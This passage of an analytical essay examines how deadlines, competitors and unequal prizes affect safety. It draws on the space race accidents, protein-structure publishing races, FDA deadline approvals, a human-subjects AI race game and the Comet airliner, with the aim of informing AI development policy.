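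Kennedy's advisers also offered him goals whose value would have grown with use, as in a diffusion race. The United States already led in satellites for communications and weather forecasting, and Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, recommended extending that lead. He wrote in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator* that communications satellites were "not as dramatic as manned flight" but had clear benefits for people throughout the world. *Evaluation of Space Program* (Johnson, 1961) listed similar projects. The government funded these projects, but on a smaller scale than the Moon program. The spending plan of May 1961 added $50 million for communications satellites and $210.5 million for the spacecraft that would carry people to the Moon.

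The case for the Moon was openly about prestige. In a report to Johnson dated 8 May 1961, NASA's administrator, James Webb, and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wrote that the Soviets led in "space spectaculars" and in the rockets needed for them, but that the United States was not behind in science, military uses or commerce. They granted that a feat such as orbiting a man might be "economically unjustified" by ordinary standards, but they still wanted missions aimed mainly at prestige, which they called "part of the battle along the fluid front of the cold war". They also thought it better to reach the Moon second than not at all, since refusing the challenge could look like weakness, so coming second still had some small value.

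Kennedy was blunter in private. In a meeting he recorded in November 1962, he told Webb that he was "not that interested in space" and that only beating the Soviets could justify the expense. He complained that the United States was ahead scientifically but nobody believed it. His example was a new particle accelerator at Stanford, which he had heard was the best in the world. "That's wonderful," he said, "but nobody knows anything about it!" Few people would notice or understand an accelerator, so it could not persuade them of the American lead as a Moon landing could.

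John Logsdon, the leading historian of the decision, reached a similar view in *The Decision to Go to the Moon* (1970), arguing that Kennedy deliberately used space to serve foreign policy. The spending supports this reading. Apollo cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project, and used rockets far larger than any missile needed. Budget officials grouped NASA with defense and foreign aid. The landings also ended in 1972, once the United States had made its political point. But in *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon* (2010), Logsdon describes Kennedy's attempts to arrange a joint expedition with the Soviet Union, which he proposed at the United Nations in September 1963. Neither country would have come second in a joint landing, so Kennedy may have wanted to avoid losing at least as much as he wanted to win.

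A contest for prestige needs an audience, and this affected testing. At a meeting that Johnson held with two senators on 3 May 1961, Webb said that NASA needed 50 launches to try things out in an orderly way but would have to manage with far fewer, and that if it announced each one, "a lot will be riding on every test". One of the senators feared that a failure of the first American crewed flight, due that week, would be tragic after so much publicity. This was less of a problem for the Soviet Union, whose officials decided to tell the press about Sputnik only after it had completed an orbit. Failure does more harm to a public program, which is a reason both to take more care with each test and to run fewer of them.

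Webb and McNamara thought haste had already done damage. After Sputnik, they wrote, American engineers had to design rockets with too little margin for error and assemble equipment in a rush. Nearly half of all attempted launches had failed to reach orbit. They blamed most of this on a lack of national planning rather than on the race itself. Their remedy was a longer-range plan with a fixed goal, so they saw the Moon landing partly as a way to reduce haste.

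### Soviet firsts and their risks

By 1964 NASA was preparing to fly Gemini, a spacecraft for two people. On 12 October that year, five months before the first Gemini crew flew, the Soviet Union put three men into orbit in Voskhod 1. The craft was a modified Vostok, the capsule in which Gagarin had flown alone. To make room, engineers took out the ejection seat, and the crew flew without the pressure suits that Vostok pilots had worn. A cabin leak would have killed them, and they had no means of escape if the rocket failed early in the ascent. The engineers did add a backup rocket for leaving orbit and another to soften the landing. They tested the complete craft in orbit once without a crew, six days before the launch.

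It is less clear how far politicians forced this on the engineers. *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), Siddiqi's history of the Soviet program, draws on the diary of Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of cosmonaut training. Kamanin wrote that Korolev was distressed in early 1964 at having to turn a one-man craft into a three-man one so quickly. The government did order the flight and wanted it that year. A popular story that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, telephoned Korolev and demanded three seats is harder to confirm, and in some accounts Korolev proposed the flight himself. Korolev did not always need a politician to hurry him, since he had earlier brought Sputnik forward because of a conference paper.

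Voskhod 2 followed in March 1965, less than four weeks after an uncrewed test craft had destroyed itself in orbit. Alexei Leonov made the first spacewalk, but his suit stiffened so much in the vacuum that he had to let air out of it to get back inside. The automatic landing system then failed, so the crew landed the craft manually and spent two nights in a snowy forest. The American Ed White made his spacewalk 11 weeks after Leonov's, so if the Soviet Union had delayed the flight to learn more about the suit, it could well have lost the first spacewalk to the United States.

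The Soviet Union flew no more crews for two years, while NASA flew ten in Gemini. Soyuz, a new and much more capable craft, was supposed to restore the lead. It did badly in all three of its uncrewed tests:

- In November 1966 the first Soyuz lost control of its orientation in orbit and destroyed itself on the way down.
- In December the escape system of the second fired on the launch pad after an aborted launch, and the rocket exploded.
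- In February 1967 a hole burned through the heat shield of the third, which came down on the frozen Aral Sea and sank.

Soyuz 1 nevertheless took off on 23 April 1967 with Vladimir Komarov aboard. A second Soyuz was supposed to launch the next day with a crew of three, dock with Soyuz 1, and transfer two of them to it. One of Soyuz 1's solar panels failed to open, so the controllers canceled the second launch and called Komarov back. His main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve tangled, and the capsule hit the ground at high speed. Komarov was the first person to die during a spaceflight.

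There is good evidence of political pressure. Diaries and memoirs from the program describe senior officials impatient for a success after two years without one. The flight came shortly before May Day, in the year of the October Revolution's fiftieth anniversary. But the people who approved the launch included engineers who knew the test results, and they seem to have believed they had fixed the faults.

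A more dramatic version is less reliable. In *Starman* (1998), a biography of Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, a former KGB officer describes a memo in which Gagarin and a group of engineers listed 203 faults in the craft. In this account, officials suppressed the memo and punished people who handled it, and Komarov refused to give up his seat because Gagarin, his backup, would have died instead. No historian has produced the memo. When NPR retold the story in 2011, Siddiqi and others questioned much of it. Many accounts still present the figure of 203 as fact.

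The case against the launch holds even without the memo, because after three poor tests a cautious program would have flown a fourth without a crew. Investigators later thought that the second Soyuz probably had the same parachute defect, so a further test might well have exposed it. This accident fits the hypothesis better than any other in the space race, because the Soviet Union badly wanted a first and skipped an obvious precaution that would have taken perhaps only a few months.

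After Komarov's death, no Soviet cosmonaut flew for 18 months. In September 1968 the uncrewed Zond 5 carried tortoises around the Moon and returned them alive, and the Soviet Union could have sent a crew on the next flight or the one after. But in November Zond 6 lost cabin pressure and crashed on landing. Soviet officials decided not to risk a crew, even though waiting meant losing, and Apollo 8 went to the Moon the following month. Von Braun had expected in 1961 that the Soviets might be the first to send a crew around the Moon by waiving safety requirements, but they held back when they were close enough to try. Komarov's death had presumably made the danger harder to ignore.

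### The fire in Apollo 1

On 25 May 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to commit to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth" within the decade. A landing that killed the astronauts would not have met that goal, and it would have badly damaged the reputation of the United States. Johnson had also asked for "every practical precaution" for the crews. Some people propose the goal as a model for AI because it included the crew's safety.

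On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in their Apollo spacecraft at Cape Kennedy, on top of an unfuelled rocket. They were due to fly on 21 February. A fire broke out, probably from a fault in the wiring, and spread almost at once because the cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure and a lot of nylon and other flammable material. The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut, and all three men died.

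The Apollo 204 Review Board, which NASA set up to investigate the fire, found signs of rushed or careless work. When the manufacturer, North American Aviation, delivered the spacecraft, 113 significant engineering changes were still outstanding, and engineers issued another 623 change orders afterward. The board criticized the design, workmanship and quality control, especially of the wiring. It also found that nobody had classed the rehearsal as hazardous, so no rescue crew or equipment suited to a cabin fire was standing by.

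NASA had known for over a year that North American was struggling. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo program, took a team to inspect the company and sent its president a long list of complaints about late deliveries, rising costs and poor quality. Phillips recommended better management, and NASA kept pressing for delivery. The flight director Gene Kranz remembered telling his staff after the fire that they had been "too gung ho about the schedule" and had ignored problems they saw every day. He published this in a memoir in 2000, so hindsight may have affected the wording.

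But the most dangerous decision, to test the Apollo capsule on the ground with pressurized pure oxygen inside, owed little to the deadline. NASA had used pure oxygen in all 16 crewed Mercury and Gemini flights because it made the cabin lighter and simpler, and it had pressurized those capsules the same way on the ground. A Senate committee concluded in 1968 that this run of success had led to "overconfidence and complacency". A slower program might have made the same mistake, though its staff would have had more chances to notice the flammable nylon in the cabin.

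The fire also doesn't fit the prediction that milestone racers guard against whatever might stop them from finishing. NASA had strong reasons to prevent such a disaster before the landing, and it guarded carefully against dangers it recognized, such as an exploding rocket. But it overlooked a danger on the ground, and a reward for safe return doesn't protect people from hazards nobody has identified.

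### Why NASA could afford to stop

The next American crew flew on 11 October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. In that time NASA and North American rebuilt the spacecraft. They designed a hatch that opened outward in a few seconds, replaced flammable materials, protected the wiring and plumbing, and filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen while the craft was on the ground. Congress created an independent panel to advise NASA on safety. Apollo 11 still landed on 20 July 1969, more than five months before the end-of-decade deadline.

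Apollo had a famous deadline, yet it stopped flying people for well over a year and still met it. This is the strongest evidence from the space race against a simple link between deadlines and neglect of safety. Three things made it easier to pause and still finish on time.

One was slack in the deadline. The dates that Kennedy's advisers gave him in the spring of 1961 were all earlier than the one he announced:

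| Source | Earliest crewed landing |
|---|---|
| Johnson | 1966 or 1967 |
| Dryden | 1967 |
| von Braun | 1967 or 1968 |
| Kennedy's public deadline | End of 1969 |

According to Logsdon, a draft of Kennedy's speech set a 1967 deadline, and Webb persuaded the White House to loosen it. That gave NASA about two extra years, roughly as long as the fire delayed the program. If Kennedy had promised 1967, NASA would probably have publicly missed the deadline whatever it did after the fire, and North American would have been under even more pressure in the months before the fire.

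Money was another. Dryden estimated in 1961 that NASA's existing ten-year program would cost $22.3 billion and that an accelerated one, with a landing in about 1967, would cost $33.7 billion. He attributed most of the difference to paying for the work in a shorter time. The estimate for the existing program had already risen from $17.9 billion when NASA allowed for adequate backups throughout. Webb and McNamara similarly asked in their report for two kinds of large rocket at once, so that trouble with one would not hold everything up. With enough money, a program can go faster by doing work in parallel instead of skipping it. Von Braun saw a limit to this, advising against a third shift for research and development and warning that long hours brought "hazards introduced by fatigue".

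The 20-month pause in crewed flights delayed the landing by much less than 20 months, because other parts of the program were also late. NASA first launched its Moon rocket, the Saturn V, without a crew in November 1967, and tested the lunar module, the craft that would land, in January 1968. Neither was ready to carry people in early 1967, when the pause began. Since NASA would have had to wait for them anyway, the pause is weak evidence that it was willing to delay the landing.

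The deadline for reaching the Moon changed how NASA tested the Saturn V. Von Braun's engineers were used to testing a rocket one stage at a time, with dummy stages on top. In 1963 George Mueller, the head of human spaceflight at NASA, told them to fly all the stages live from the first launch, because the old method would take too long. Many of them thought this was reckless, but the first flight went almost perfectly. The change meant that NASA needed several fewer launches. There was also a respectable engineering argument for it, since testing the complete rocket reveals faults that tests of separate stages miss. Running fewer tests doesn't necessarily make a program less safe, but it is hard to tell in advance which tests can be skipped, and Mueller was partly lucky.

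### Apollo 8

On the second Saturn V flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two engines in the second stage shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart. NASA planned to put a crew on the next flight to test the lunar module in orbit around the Earth, but the module arrived in Florida in June with more than 100 defects. In August, George Low, who now managed the Apollo spacecraft program, suggested leaving the module behind and sending the crew to the Moon instead.

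Apollo 8 launched on 21 December 1968 and orbited the Moon ten times. It was the first crewed flight of the Saturn V and the first time people had left low Earth orbit. The crew depended on a single engine to get out of lunar orbit. In 1970, an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon, and the astronauts survived by using the lunar module's engine and air. Apollo 8 had no lunar module, so the same explosion would have killed its crew.

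Historians disagree about how much the Soviet Union influenced the new plan. American intelligence had warned that a Soviet crew might soon fly around the Moon, and NASA's managers knew of this warning. But the lunar module's delay gave Low sufficient reason to change the plan. Otherwise, NASA would have had to leave the Saturn V idle for months or hurry the module. Under the new plan, engineers had until March 1969 to correct the module's problems before a crew relied on it. NASA also delayed the final decision until November. By then, the redesigned spacecraft had carried a crew for 11 days in Earth orbit, and engineers had found fixes for the rocket's faults, though they had tested them only on the ground.

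The Apollo 8 decision is hard to judge as good or bad for safety, because NASA took a large, deliberate risk in one part of the program and gained time in another. It does show that NASA was still willing to gamble after the fire. If one of the risks had gone wrong, Apollo 8 would now be the standard example of a race that killed people. The record probably understates how much danger the race created, because accidents lead to inquiries and reports, while hurried flights that succeed are remembered as triumphs.

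### Safety after the finish line

After Apollo 11 landed, more flights could add little to American prestige and could still damage it. In 1970 NASA canceled the last three planned landings, mainly to save money. *After Apollo?* (Logsdon, 2015) shows that President Nixon also wanted to drop Apollo 16 and 17, partly because he feared an accident before the 1972 election. The winner of a milestone race still has reason to care about harm, because a disaster can spoil the victory while the public is still watching, and the easiest way to avoid one is to stop.

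NASA went on to build the space shuttle with less money and fewer people to check the work. Figures that Senator Al Gore released in 1986 show that NASA had cut its quality-control staff by about 70% since 1970, while its total workforce had fallen by only about a third.

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals had stiffened in the cold. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended that NASA wait for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

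The 1986 report of the presidential commission led by William Rogers has a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program". The commission found that Apollo's extensive safety organization, with its overlapping checks, had become ineffective by 1986. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety and quality across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth of his time on flight safety. At two of the main centers, safety staff reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. Nobody invited a safety representative to the discussion with Thiokol's engineers. The commission thought NASA might have coped with the pressure of its schedule if it had kept Apollo's thorough procedures.

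The decline after 1970 is what one would expect if NASA had invested in safety to help it win the race, and then had won. A more ordinary explanation is that Congress and the White House had cut NASA's budget, and managers saved where the effects were least visible. These explanations can both be true, because NASA had been funded to win and lost both money and safety staff once it had won. A milestone race can pay for a great deal of safety, but the funding lasts only as long as people care about the race.

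The schedule pressure on *Challenger* was more like that of a diffusion race. NASA had promised that the shuttle would provide cheap, routine access to orbit, and it was competing for customers with the European rocket Ariane. It flew nine missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission found that this rate was beyond the system's resources, and that technicians were taking parts from one shuttle to get another ready. After the first four flights, NASA declared the shuttle "operational", and several safety offices then lost staff or functions. No announced first was at stake in January 1986, although having the teacher Christa McAuliffe on board had drawn extra public attention. This supports the rival hypothesis that any reward for speed will reduce care.

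The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes that managers knowingly traded safety for the schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that engineers and managers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, judged it acceptable each time, and so come to treat it as normal, without anyone having to break a rule. Her account resembles the history of pure oxygen in Apollo, where success had also made a danger look familiar. In Vaughan's account, schedule pressure helped make each small concession seem reasonable, but removing the deadline would not by itself have made people re-examine the seals.

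The loss of *Columbia* is a clearer example of a deadline without a race. Insulating foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch on 16 January 2003. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its seven crew members. NASA was then working toward a fixed date, 19 February 2004, for launching the part that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The station had gone billions of dollars over budget, and NASA's leaders wanted to prove to the White House and Congress that they could keep a promise. Russia was a partner in the station, so there was no competitor to beat.

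The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined this date in its 2003 report. NASA would have had to launch ten flights in less than 16 months to meet it, and managers had received a screen saver that counted down the seconds. In October 2002, foam had broken off another shuttle and dented part of a booster. If managers had formally classed this as an anomaly, NASA would have had to deal with it before flying again. They instead assigned a study and let the next two flights go ahead, the second of which was *Columbia*. While *Columbia* was in orbit, the manager in charge of the mission worried about how a foam problem might affect the next launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue the request.

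The board concluded that the 19 February 2004 deadline had influenced many decisions before Columbia's launch and may well have influenced how managers treated both foam strikes. This fits the evidence, but the board put at least as much weight on habits that had persisted since before the *Challenger* accident, years of tight budgets, and a safety organization that still depended on the program it was checking. Foam had been falling off shuttles since the first flight in 1981, long before NASA set the deadline.

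Apollo had a far more famous deadline than the space station and a far larger prize, but it also had about two years to spare, money for backups, and an accident that everybody had seen. The station's managers had almost no spare time, too little money, and a warning they could put off dealing with. This evidence suggests that a deadline does the most harm when a short delay means missing it and the people in charge have nothing to give up except safety. A competitor can create that situation, as the American program did for Soyuz 1, and so can a promise to a budget office.

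## What studies of deadlines and scientific priority have measured

The space race produced only a few fatal accidents, and each had several causes, so it is hard to say how much the race contributed. Economists and political scientists have measured the effects of hurry more precisely in work that people repeat thousands of times. They have studied scientists competing to publish first and drug regulators working to deadlines, and experimenters have had volunteers race each other for money.

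### Scientists racing to publish

Scientists earn much of the credit for a discovery by publishing it first. Charles Darwin complained that naming a species after whoever first described it put "a premium on hasty and careless work". Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether this worry holds for structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A biologist grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them, and adjusts a model until it fits the data. Better crystals and more rounds of adjustment make the result more accurate, but they take time.

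Biologists deposit protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which uses the same software to check the quality of each one. Hill and Stein combined three of the archive's measures: how fine the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data that the biologist held back, and how much of the protein has implausible angles. Few other fields have such an objective measure of how carefully people worked.

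Hill and Stein also needed to know which proteins looked most valuable before anyone had solved their structures. They took more than 4,000 characteristics that a biologist could see in advance, such as the organism, the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They used a statistical method to select those that best predicted how often other scientists would cite the structure in its first three years. The prediction explains only about 18% of the variation in citations. They call the predicted value the project's potential, and compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th.

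Among 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, those with high potential differed in three ways:

- They were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race between teams, compared with about 6% for structures with low potential.
- Biologists took about two and a half months less to get from X-ray data to a finished structure, which usually took 1.8 years for structures with low potential.
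- Their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The drop in quality is large enough to matter for drug design, which requires a fairly precise protein structure. By one common standard, about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures were too coarse for this purpose.

Hill and Stein's model explains why competition is fiercer for promising proteins. If we ignore the drawback of delay itself, a team that has started a project expects credit of P × Q × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂]. P is the project's potential, and Q is the quality of the work, which rises with time. The probability π that the team finishes first falls with time, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares of the project's value that go to the first and second teams. P raises the rewards for first and second place by the same proportion, so it has no direct effect on how long the team should work. In this model, a higher P makes teams hurry only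 by attracting competitors, which makes each extra month of work carry a greater risk of losing.

### How much the runner-up keeps

The gap between θ₁ and θ₂, which matters a great deal in this model, turns out to be modest. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race to publish received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. If citations measure credit, the loser gets about 44% of the pair's total credit. In a draft of the same paper, Hill and Stein (2023) found that losing reduced the chance of publishing at all by only 2.6%, and concluded that these contests are "not winner-take-all".

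Suppose, as an invented example, that a team has an even chance of finishing first, and that another month of work would improve its structure by 4% but raise its risk of losing by five percentage points. If the runner-up gets 79% as much credit as the winner, the extra risk lowers the team's expected credit by about 1.2%, so it should take the month. If the runner-up gets nothing, the same risk lowers it by 10%, and the team should publish now.

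It is therefore a little surprising that biologists rush as much as they do. They may overestimate what they would lose by finishing second, or care about prestige that citations don't measure. In either case, a race can make people less careful even if it isn't winner-take-all.

### Competition or difficulty?

Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the estimated effect by only about 10%, which suggests that the effect is not mainly due to important proteins being harder to solve well. The same senior scientist also tended to do worse work on projects with higher potential, so the effect is not just a result of reckless scientists choosing important proteins.

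A better check comes from structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible so that other scientists can use the results. They care much less about being first, and they published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for ordinary laboratories. Quality fell in both groups as the potential of the proteins rose, but it fell by 0.4 standard deviations more in the ordinary laboratories. Difficulty alone should not produce that gap, because it should lower quality equally in both groups. The gap is about 60% of the ordinary laboratories' total decline, and the rest could reflect difficulty or some remaining competition among the genomics groups. On proteins with low potential, the two groups did work of similar quality.

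The genomics groups also finished sooner, taking 0.6 years on average compared with 1.7, mostly because they seldom wrote papers. Elapsed time is therefore a poor measure of care when groups spend it on different tasks. The same problem arises when comparing how many weeks two AI companies spend testing their models.

Structures that were actually in a race took about five months less than others but were no worse in quality, which fits the theory badly. Hill and Stein reply that they could identify a race only when both teams deposited a structure, whereas biologists react to competitors they merely fear. Their survey of biologists gives this some support. Respondents put the chance of a competitor at 57% for a project of medium importance and 72% for an important one, but only about 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were in a race that Hill and Stein could detect.

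In an experiment within the same survey, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told a randomly chosen group that another team was almost certainly doing the same work. That group said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who expected no competitor. Their score for checks before submission, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. A larger survey of 8,237 scientists in several fields mostly found effects in the same direction. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the archive data, but fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted replied, and people may not admit that they would skip checks.

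Later teams eventually recovered about three-quarters of the quality that structures had lost to racing, usually by repeating the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming that repeating a typical structure costs $120,000.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has deadlines but no competitor. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund the FDA's drug reviews, and in return the agency aims to decide on 90% of applications by a target date. The target is six months for priority drugs. For other drugs, it was 12 months at first and 10 months from 1997. If the agency misses its targets, it could lose fees that pay its staff. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines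 Set by Congress*.

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a drug as having a problem if the FDA withdrew it or added a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, which would leave few other drugs for comparison. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too, and he put the raw data online. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*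 gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. The corrected gap is threefold, down from nearly fivefold, and is based on about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first showed that deadlines affect when the FDA approves drugs. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals of standard drugs bunched in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth after it was shortened to 10. It is hard to explain that shift by anything except the deadline.

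The evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the treatment, and the company's experience. However, the FDA did not assign approval dates at random, and reviewers may approve clearly good drugs early and still be debating doubtful ones as the deadline approaches. But the most doubtful drugs presumably take the longest, and the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which would tend to reduce the measured difference.

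Some of the harm may come from the last stage of review, when the FDA settles a drug's label and the plans for managing its risks. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that officials neglect this work as a deadline approaches. If so, a warning added later may mean that the FDA approved a reasonable drug before finishing its label, rather than that it approved a bad drug.

Deadlines can matter even when no law sets them. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), found that regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. These drugs later had more reported side effects, including hospitalizations and deaths. Cohen, Gurun and Li argue that officials hurry to finish pending applications at these times. Because the timing of a holiday is unrelated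 to how dangerous a drug is, the extra side effects are harder to explain by difficult cases taking longer, though officials still choose which applications to rush.

### Volunteers in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the game from Han's earlier model into an online experiment. They analyzed the choices of 338 participants playing in pairs. Each participant ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round, after seeing the competitor's previous choice and position. As in the model, unsafe development earned more immediately and moved the company forward one and a half steps instead of one.

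The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so players didn't know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development then faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. The risk was proportionally lower for winners who had chosen unsafe development less often.

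Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks would predict how they played. But participants in the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe development about equally often, and their results on a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group only after seeing the early results.

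They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices from the second round onward. A positive coefficient in this table means that unsafe development became more likely:

| Situation | Coefficient | Odds of choosing unsafe development |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor chose it in the previous round | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 1.8 times as high |
| The participant is one step further ahead, and both were safe in the previous round | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | 0.7 times as high |
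| The participant chose it in the first round | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | 1.2 times as high |

The first row, for participants who had been safe in the previous round, is the most convincing. But the effect was smaller in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being generally more reckless than others. The coefficient there was 0.282 (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both people were reckless anyway.

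The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is barely significant, and it loses significance (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out first-round choices. It also applies mainly when both participants have just made safe choices. When a participant has just made an unsafe choice and the competitor a safe one, the coefficients add up to +0.17, so being ahead is associated with slightly more risk-taking. The rules also gave participants who were behind another reason to take risks, because only those who won or tied could suffer the setback, and it could not affect someone who was sure to lose.

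Every participant faced the same kind of race, with one competitor and a prize much larger than the income from the rounds. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people behave differently in milestone and diffusion races.

Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) found that professional weightlifters, who must announce the weight they will attempt, took the most risk when they were just behind the leaders and less when they were far behind. In a research game run by Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex (2019), volunteers who competed to answer first gathered less information and made more mistakes.

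Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2025) drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing wargame about the future of AI, and reported that races between players tended to be destabilizing. Players made more complex decisions than participants in the online experiment, but the findings rely on facilitators' observations, and no comparison group played without a race.

### A date, a competitor and an unequal prize

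A fixed date, a competitor and an unequal prize usually come together in a milestone race, but the studies separate them to some extent:

| Comparison | Fixed date | Competitor | Unequal prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved just before a deadline and at other times | Differs | None | None |
| Biologists told to expect a competitor and those told not to | None | Differs | Same for both |
| Ordinary laboratories and structural genomics groups | None | Possible for both | Matters much less to the genomics groups |
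| Participants in the AI race game | None | One for everybody, but behavior differs | Same for everybody |

The drug studies suggest that a deadline can reduce care even without a competitor, if missing it is costly or just embarrassing. NASA's deadline for the space station seems to have had the same effect. An AI company that has promised investors a launch in a particular month could be under this pressure even without a serious competitor.

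A competitor makes people hurry even without a fixed date, as the survey of biologists shows. But in Hill and Stein's model, teams hurry only because the first team gets more credit than the second. If θ₁ and θ₂ were equal, the chance of losing would drop out of the calculation, and a team would have no reason to publish early. The genomics groups come closest to this case. They could still have competitors on the same protein but had much less to lose by coming second, and the quality of their work fell less on the most sought-after proteins.

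The genomics groups resemble competitors in a diffusion race in that they wanted other scientists to use their structures. But they had public funding and did not depend on winning users from each other, so they show what happens when people care less about the race rather than when they race for adoption.

A direct test of the hypothesis would keep the competitors and the total reward the same while moving the reward from the finish to later use, and none of these studies does this. Experimenters could run such a test with the AI race game by shrinking the 100-unit prize and paying more for each round. But that change alone makes little difference in Han and colleagues' model, so the experiment would also need a version in which participants caught being unsafe lose their sales.

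## How races for adoption treat safety: aircraft, reactors and vaccines

Without a direct test, the best evidence on races for adoption comes from industries in which companies have competed to sell a dangerous technology.

Economists have long argued that this kind of competition can protect buyers. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler modeled a seller that can save money by lowering quality in ways buyers notice only after paying. The seller will keep quality up if the profit it expects from repeat customers exceeds the saving. Competition can therefore be too fierce to protect buyers, because a company that barely covers its costs has little future profit to lose.

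Suppose skipping a safety test saves a company G in time and money, but raises the chance of a serious accident by p. If an accident would cost the company C in lost customers, repairs, fines and compensation, the company gains by skipping the test when G is more than p × C. C tends to grow as people adopt a product, because the company has more future sales to lose, more users notice failures, more people can sue, and governments usually set up a regulator.

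But a race for market share also raises G, because the company that delivers first can win orders that last for years. C leaves out harm to outsiders that the company never pays for. The company also has to guess p, and it may sell hundreds of units of a new product before the first one fails.

### The Comet and the 707

The British company de Havilland built the Comet, which became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers when it entered service with the British airline BOAC on 2 May 1952. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, several companies wanted to be first. The Avro Jetliner first flew only two weeks after the Comet in 1949, though it never went into production. The competition was partly a milestone race, but de Havilland also needed airlines to keep buying the Comet.

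The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) gives the history of the Comet project. The buyers signed a contract in January 1947, two and a half years before a prototype flew, so de Havilland could prepare its factory early. The company was thorough in the tests it knew about. At the Comet's cruising height, cabin pressure exceeded the outside pressure by about 8¼ pounds per square inch, some 50% more than usual. British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times this difference without permanent damage, and de Havilland tested the Comet's to twice the difference. The company and its regulator believed that a cabin that passed this test would not fail from fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads.

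Engineers began to doubt this in mid-1952, when the Comet was already carrying passengers. In July 1953 de Havilland began repeatedly raising and lowering the pressure in a test section of the cabin, which lasted at least 16,000 cycles before it cracked at the corner of a window. This looked reassuring, because the company expected each Comet to make only 10,000 flights. But de Havilland had earlier taken the same section to twice the normal operating pressure, which changed the metal around the windows so that it lasted longer. The Comets in service had not been through this, and their cabins could fail after about 1,000 flights.

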